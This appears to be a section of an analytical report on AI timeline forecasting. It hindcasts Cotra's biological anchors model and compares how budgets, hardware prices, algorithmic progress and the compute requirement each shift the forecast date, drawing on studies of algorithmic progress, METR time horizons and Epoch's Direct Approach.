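In the 2010 run with $10,000, the developer is 12.2 orders of magnitude short of the requirement in 2025. Using the real compute and algorithms that improve threefold a year reduces the gap to 5.9 orders of magnitude. Affordable compute accounts for 4.4 of the 6.3 orders of magnitude removed, and algorithms account for 1.9. In the 2016 run, affordable compute accounts for 4.1 and algorithms again for 1.9.

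The last column breaks down the error in the model's estimated distance from transformative AI, with Cotra's requirement held fixed as in the hindcasts. In that column, budgets are the largest source of error for any rate up to threefold a year. The earlier columns show how badly a forecaster in 2010 or 2016 would have misjudged the growth of effective compute. They also apply to a forecaster who based a requirement on the technology of the time, without knowing the algorithms of 2020.

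### Why the measured rates differ

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of published language models. The paper estimated how much of the improvement in performance came from larger models and more data, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. From 2012 to 2023 the total gain was about 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year.

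*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this approach to the way economists measure technical progress, as the part of growth that capital and labour don't explain. The weakness of both is that anything researchers leave out of the other inputs, or measure badly, gets counted as progress. Newer models also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Another researcher, Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this kind of bias may reduce the 22,000 by about a factor of ten. That would lower the rate to twofold a year and make budgets the largest factor in both hindcasts.

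Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same score. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the improvements in one model gave only 7.9, so multiplying gains from separate studies can exaggerate progress. The total stayed below 100 even after including estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each input.

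Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that matter more in larger runs. One is the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, a network that reads text one step at a time. The LSTM had been the usual design for language, and Google's 2016 translator used it. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy standard and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this gap to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed at that size by a factor of 352.

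The other change was in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. A rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. The two rules give about the same result in small runs, but in a run of 1.3e22 FLOP the later one needs 3.7 times less compute.

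With a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the total is about 3,400, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 is still 6.5 times this total. Better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much higher rate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and an average using subjective weights is 60-fold.

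MIRI's estimate includes improvements from the later stages of training, while Ho and colleagues concentrated on the first stage. It also measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's abilities falls. A developer catching up has advantages that one at the frontier lacks. For example, it can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the larger one's compute won't appear in the small model's total. A transformative model would be the first of its kind, so progress at the frontier matters more for Cotra's forecast. MIRI expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, which is wide enough to include Ho and colleagues' rate.

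The image-recognition rate may be too low for the opposite reason. Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at AlexNet's level, which takes very little compute by later standards. If the largest improvements appear mainly in large training runs, a test at that level would miss much of the progress. But Hernandez and Brown also studied a different kind of network on a different task, so this may not be the whole explanation.

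### Gains that need a large run

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme case to show why the usual way of dividing progress between compute and algorithms can fail. In this case, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. After that, further discoveries add nothing until developers buy more chips, so it makes little sense to ask how much progress came from algorithms alone.

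*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many models on one scale of capability, describes a milder case. Let a model's capability be

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

A better algorithm can raise b, which moves the whole line up and saves small and large developers the same factor of compute. Cotra's model and the hindcasts assume this kind of progress. An algorithm that raises k makes the line steeper, so it may save a small developer almost no compute and a large one a factor of a hundred. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that all progress raises b, but the paper allows that some might raise k.

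The evidence conflicts on whether new algorithms changed how performance scales with size. Ho and colleagues tested for such changes and found them too small to include in their main model. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly at several sizes, which avoids having to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its compute. But their largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across several orders of magnitude to reach a typical 2023 training run. A small error in the slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. They also acknowledge that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as large transformers, and a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Their experiments are better evidence that scale matters than that the multiplier has any particular value.

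An example shows how this affects the split. Suppose a forecaster expects the largest run to use 1e22 FLOP with old algorithms, but it uses 1e26 FLOP with new ones. The new algorithms multiply effective compute by 1,000 in a run of 1e22 FLOP and by 30,000 in a run of 1e26 FLOP. The table gives the effective compute, in terms of the old algorithms, for each combination of run size and algorithms.

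| Compute in the run | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 FLOP | 1e22 | 1e25 |
| 1e26 FLOP | 1e26 | 3e30 |

The forecast was too low by 8.5 orders of magnitude, and whether compute or algorithms account for more of that error depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the compute first raises the forecast by 4 orders of magnitude, from 1e22 to 1e26, and the new algorithms add the remaining 4.5, so algorithms appear to be the larger error. Correcting the algorithms first raises it by 3, from 1e22 to 1e25, and the extra compute adds 5.5, so compute appears to be the larger error. The results differ because 1.5 orders of magnitude require both the new algorithms and the larger run. One could divide these equally between the two, but only as a convention.

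The measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the runs keep getting larger. The same models' gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline is zero.

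For the hindcasts, the error table uses rates from the large runs that developers actually made. This is equivalent to correcting compute first, and it gives algorithms the largest possible share of the error. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the algorithmic gain at about 20-fold for a run of 1e16 FLOP and 3,400-fold for one of 1.3e22, so each extra order of magnitude of compute adds about 0.36 orders of magnitude to the gain. If that slope also held for larger runs, the compute missing from the 2010 run would account for 1.6 orders of magnitude of algorithmic gain, and the compute missing from the 2016 run for 1.5.

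Subtracting those amounts from algorithms' contribution changes the ranking. At threefold a year, the contribution falls from 5.7 to 4.0 orders of magnitude in the 2010 run and from 3.4 to 1.9 in the 2016 run, which puts algorithms behind budgets in both. These numbers are only illustrative, because the slope is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. But the correction doesn't have to be very accurate to change the ranking, because at that rate algorithms lead by only about one order of magnitude in either run before it is applied.

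Budgets also depended on algorithms. Developers had less reason to pay for a very large LSTM than for a very large transformer, because LSTMs gained less from extra compute. Without the transformer, spending might have levelled off sooner, and the forecast of slow budget growth would have been more accurate. Some of the 4.5 and 2.6 orders of magnitude in the budget column may therefore be due to the transformer, which was invented in 2017 and which neither forecaster could have known about.

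## Whether the compute requirement matters more than the budget

Budgets caused most of the hindcasts' error in affordable compute. That comparison left out Cotra's compute requirement because nobody can yet measure how much compute a transformative model needs. A wrong requirement could still move the forecast date further than a wrong budget. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls the requirement "a very important driver of model outputs", although it compares only the other inputs. All the inputs could be compared by how many years each one moves the date.

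### How far each input moves the date

The table changes one input at a time in the 2010 run with a $10,000 budget and the 2016 run with a $1 million budget. The dates are this report's own calculations, made with the log formula. The calculations convert each compute requirement from 2020 algorithms to those of the run's starting year.

| Input changed | 2010 run | 2016 run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2064 | 2085 |
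| Budget: Cotra's path, $1 billion in 2025 and rising to 1 percent of GDP | 2041 | 2058 |
| Price: fastest trend considered for that year | 2053 | 2054 |
| Algorithms: threefold improvement a year | 2040 | 2042 |
| Requirement: one human lifetime, unadjusted (1e24 FLOP) | 2029 | 2029 |
| Requirement: lifetime anchor (1e28) | 2042 | 2050 |
| Requirement: short-horizon network (1e31) | 2051 | 2065 |
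| Requirement: long-horizon network (1e38) | 2074 | 2101 |
| Requirement: evolution anchor (1e41) | 2083 | 2116 |

Cotra's budget path brings the 2010 forecast forward by 23 years, the same as spending at her ceiling from the start would. That ceiling is 7.2 orders of magnitude above $10,000, and in this run each order of magnitude of spending brings the forecast forward by 3.2 years.

The requirement would have to be about seven orders of magnitude lower to have the same effect. Cotra's distribution is wide enough to allow that. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* describes it as giving non-negligible probability to everything from 1e24 to 1e50 FLOP. But the full width exaggerates the likely error. By a rough count from her medians and weights, only a few percent of the probability is below 1e28 FLOP, and the middle half is between about 1e32 and 1e39. Requirements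 of 1e32 and 1e39 FLOP give dates of 2055 and 2077, nine years before and thirteen years after the central date.

So if Cotra's distribution is about right, the budget probably matters more in the 2010 run. The conclusion is weaker for anyone who thinks she put the distribution in the wrong place, and Cotra allowed for large disagreements. She gave a 10 percent chance that no anchor is high enough, but thought 25 percent was defensible, which would move the date to about 2067. She gave an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon network or something requiring less compute would work, but could see someone putting it nearer a third. The median would then be in the evolution anchor's range or beyond it, which would move the date at least as far from 2064 as many budget errors would.

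If algorithms improve threefold each year, the 2010 forecast moves 24 years earlier, to 2040, which is a slightly larger shift than the budget causes. This includes raising the 2010 compute requirement from 1e36 to 6e39 FLOP to match the faster rate. Without that correction, the date would be 2035. However, the 2040 date requires algorithms to improve by 9.5 orders of magnitude after 2020. Under Cotra's highest limit of five orders of magnitude, the date becomes 2061, so the faster rate makes little difference.

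The requirement also matters less when compute and algorithms improve quickly. The gap between the short- and long-horizon anchors is seven orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to cross at the rates in the 2010 run but only six if compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Budgets probably can't grow fast enough to sustain that for six years, since they would reach Cotra's ceiling in the early 2030s. Still, the slow growth assumed in the hindcasts accounts for part of the requirement's influence on them.

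### The lifetime anchor as a test

Developers have already tried the lowest of these requirements. A brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in a lifetime by Cotra's estimate. With 2010 algorithms the requirement rises to 1e25, which the $10,000 run reaches in 2029. Real developers passed the original 1e24 well before then. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* puts Google's 2022 language model PaLM at about 2.5e24 FLOP. PaLM did not transform the economy, so one lifetime of brain computation was not enough, at least in the way Google used it.

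Cotra had expected this. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, the video game system OpenAI Five on 200, and GPT-3 on about 100, and none was close to transformative. She thought that for the lifetime anchor to be right, a transformative model would probably have to be at least ten thousand times smaller than she expected and learn from lessons lasting one to ten seconds, or be large but need far less data than existing trends suggested. The anchor also implied that economic growth could jump from about 3 percent a year to 30 percent without passing through the rates in between.

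Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 1e28 FLOP, is harder to rule out. GPT-6 Astra used almost 1e27 FLOP, according to the outside estimate. If the compute needed halves every three years, as Cotra assumed, that is equivalent to about 4e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is below the median. It is equivalent to 2e28 FLOP if the compute needed halves every 16 months, and 7e29 if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, both above the median.

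None of the three figures reaches the short-horizon anchor's median of 1e31, which assumes lessons of about 32 seconds. In 2022, Cotra took the version with one-second lessons more seriously. That version requires about 3e29, which Astra has passed if algorithms improve threefold a year.

Training runs can exceed an anchor's median without refuting the anchor, because half of its probability lies above the median. A run that falls short gives only a fairly weak lower bound on the requirement, since the developer may have had enough compute but the wrong data or training tasks. On the same rough count, removing everything below 1e29 FLOP from Cotra's distribution eliminates less than a tenth of its probability and moves the median date about a year later. We have learned little about the requirement from six years of much larger training runs, but one year's accounts can show that a budget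 forecast was wrong by several orders of magnitude.

Even the arrival of transformative AI wouldn't settle how much compute it would have required with 2020 algorithms, which is what Cotra estimated. Suppose a 1e29 FLOP training run produces it in 2030. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed every three years, the requirement with 2020 algorithms was about 1e30 FLOP. If progress cut it threefold every year, the requirement was about 6e33 FLOP. Researchers would know how much compute the run used, but would still disagree about the 2020 requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

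### Has anything transformative arrived?

AI clearly does not meet Cotra's original definition of transformative AI, because the economy isn't growing ten times as fast as before. Her 2022 revision is harder to apply because it counts automating most AI research as nearly enough. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure suggests rapid change but does not show that a model can do most of the research.

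*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests two signs that should make people reconsider long timelines: AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Neither sign would amount to transformative AI in Cotra's original sense, and the Anthropic figure falls short of the second even by the company's way of counting.

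Their review, which language models drafted and researchers at the policy institute RAND checked, also finds that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. The choice of definition can put a forecast off by decades. In one survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

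The length of the tasks that AI can do is also open to different interpretations. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tests. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that METR's earlier results rule out the anchor based on seconds, because AI can already do most tasks of that length and isn't yet transformative. He also thinks horizons of years are probably unnecessary, since people can usually divide a long project into shorter pieces.

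But METR measures how long a task takes a person, which can be very different from Cotra's horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model. Cotra described one view in which learning to predict what comes next takes almost all the training compute, and a model then needs very little further training to apply the same concepts to longer tasks. If models trained mostly on short-horizon tasks can do work that takes a person a day, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor rather than against it. Developers now also train models directly on longer tasks, though, so short-horizon training may not fully explain the results. On balance, METR's results probably favour a lower compute requirement than Cotra's median. Using the short-horizon figure would make the 2010 forecast 13 years earlier.

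Cotra also expected the necessary horizon to shrink over time, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would include this change. A shorter horizon would count partly as algorithmic progress and partly as a lower compute requirement, so the boundary between those two inputs is uncertain.

### What an earlier author would have written

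A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 would have lacked the scaling experiments behind Cotra's neural-network and genome anchors. The lifetime and evolution anchors don't depend on those experiments, and most of the biology they use was already available in 2010.

The earlier author could also have compared machines with nature, as Cotra did. Such comparisons depend little on the algorithms of 2020, as David Schneider-Joseph pointed out in a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*. Somebody who made them in 2010 would naturally have treated the result as the compute needed with 2010 algorithms. With Cotra's central 1e35 FLOP, that moves the forecast from 2064 to 2061, or from 2040 to 2033 if algorithms improve threefold a year.

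These original reconstructions attach each requirement to the algorithms of the vantage year. A lifetime is a billion seconds.

| How the author gets the requirement | FLOP | 2010 run | 2016 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's brain estimate for a lifetime | 1e23 | 2023 | 2022 |
| The same, times 1,000 for inefficiency | 1e26 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Kurzweil's brain estimate for a lifetime, times 1,000 | 2e28 | 2040 | 2049 |
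| Brain-sized network, one second of experience per parameter | 3e30 | 2046 | 2060 |
| All of evolution | 1e41 | 2080 | 2114 |

The fourth row uses Cotra's model size but replaces the scaling experiments with a guess of one training example per parameter. She made the same guess in her calculation for a mouse genome. For a model of this size, her scaling formula gives about two examples per parameter, so an author without the formula would have been wrong by only about a factor of two.

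Omitting the horizon, which is how long a model must wait for useful feedback, would have mattered much more. Extending each example from one second to about nine hours, the middle of Cotra's medium-horizon range, multiplies 3e30 FLOP by 32,000, to about 1e35. An earlier author who left this out would have underestimated the compute requirement by 4.5 orders of magnitude, a difference of 14 years in the 2010 run.

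An author at the time would more likely have followed Moravec and Kurzweil and used one of the lower requirements instead of the evolution estimate. With $10,000 and a requirement based on Moravec's figure, the forecast would have been between 2023 and 2032. That looks better today than 2064, but it combines a budget that was far too small with a requirement that was probably also too small. Correcting only the budget would have moved the forecast into the past, because $100 million would have bought enough compute by 2020 even with the thousandfold allowance.

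### Do the high and low anchors cancel out?

Alexander argues that the stranger anchors hardly affect Cotra's result. The highest and lowest ones cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with horizons of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. The 2010 run supports his argument, since the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2062, compared with 2064 for the middle of the distribution.

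The cancellation follows from Cotra's weights, which put 35 percent of the probability on each side of the medium-horizon network, so a median near the medium-horizon anchor does not independently confirm that anchor. The halfway point between the lifetime and evolution anchors, in orders of magnitude, is also about 3e34 FLOP, the same as the medium-horizon figure, so an author could get that number by averaging the two extremes without knowing anything about how networks learn.

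Alexander also says that the choice of horizon matters little when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross, but Cotra's short- and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half that distance. Their dates in the 2010 run are about as far apart as the dates with the smallest and largest budgets. The anchors offset each other only in the median, so somebody with good reason to choose one of them would get a very different forecast.

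A 2026 reply on LessWrong rejects the defence altogether. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same quantity with independent errors. It can also help when somebody is unsure which of several explanations is right, but only if a sound process produced them. According to the reply, the process behind the anchors was probably not sound, because more than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from creatures like nematodes. It gives the example of an economist who forecasts 2.5 percent growth but includes a 10 percent chance of the Second Coming and a 10 percent chance that aliens share their technology. The two extremes might cancel out, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast.

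The reply is right that cancellation doesn't make an estimate sound. The comparison with the economist is less fair, because Cotra included evolution as a very compute-intensive way to produce intelligence that is known to have worked once. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method in those terms, although he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised with him. An anchor can be useful as a bound even if nobody expects developers to copy it. But the date depends on where the compute requirement falls between the bounds, and bounds 13 orders of magnitude apart give little information about that.

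The reply's discussion of rough estimates identifies a more serious problem. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer wrong by a factor of about five. Cotra's training formula also has five uncertain terms. If each were off by one order of magnitude, the total would typically be off by a little over two orders of magnitude, or seven years in the 2010 run. But one of the terms, the horizon, is much less certain than that. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years, a range of nine orders of magnitude, so careful work on the other four terms can't compensate for a bad guess about the horizon.

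The reply also argues that developers have found another way to improve models, by letting them do more computation when they answer a question. It notes that GPT-5 used no more than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. If extra computation during answering can replace some of the training, a transformative model has no single training requirement. One commenter answered that running a model this way soon costs more than hiring a person, so the method cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training. Alexander also thinks the effect was probably too small to explain the biological anchors model's error. Cotra's method does have this gap, but the reply does not estimate how much training compute the extra computation could save.

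### A requirement without biology

Epoch AI's Direct Approach tries to estimate the compute requirement without basing it on the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from scaling laws, which *Now this is forecasting* describes as numerical relationships between a model's size, training data, cost and performance. With more training compute, a language model predicts human writing more accurately. As its error shrinks, a trained expert needs to read more of the model's output before recognising that no person wrote it.

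The method is to choose a length of output that matches a demanding job, then use the scaling law to find how much compute a model would need to be indistinguishable from a person over that length. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as a possible upper bound. A model that can imitate a skilled worker so closely should be able to do the work, but a model might be useful without imitating anyone that well.

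*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gives a central estimate of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and argues that 1e40 FLOP is a reasonable hard upper bound. After conversion to 2010 algorithms, the central range gives 2049 to 2065 in the $10,000 run, and the upper bound gives 2081. In the 2016 run, the central range gives 2061 to 2086.

This range is much narrower than Cotra's distribution, and it overlaps her short- and medium-horizon estimates. This overlap is some evidence for those anchors, because the Direct Approach does not depend on how much computation a brain performs. The two methods are not fully independent, though, since both extend scaling experiments far beyond the models researchers had trained. The Direct Approach also assumes that imitating a person's output for long enough amounts to doing the person's job. A model could match most of the text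 and still get the few most important decisions wrong, in which case the supposed upper bound might be too low.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the compute requirement with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, as Cotra does, and is presented as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation might predict. Its default inputs give a median of 2036, compared with Cotra's 2050. Those defaults also include faster spending growth and algorithmic progress, so the earlier date doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the biological anchors. The hindcasts separate the two effects better. At 2010 growth rates, using the Direct Approach's central range for the requirement changes the forecast by at most 15 years, less than replacing the $10,000 budget with Cotra's spending path does. A forecaster in 2010 could not have used the Direct Approach, because the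 scaling laws it needs did not yet exist.
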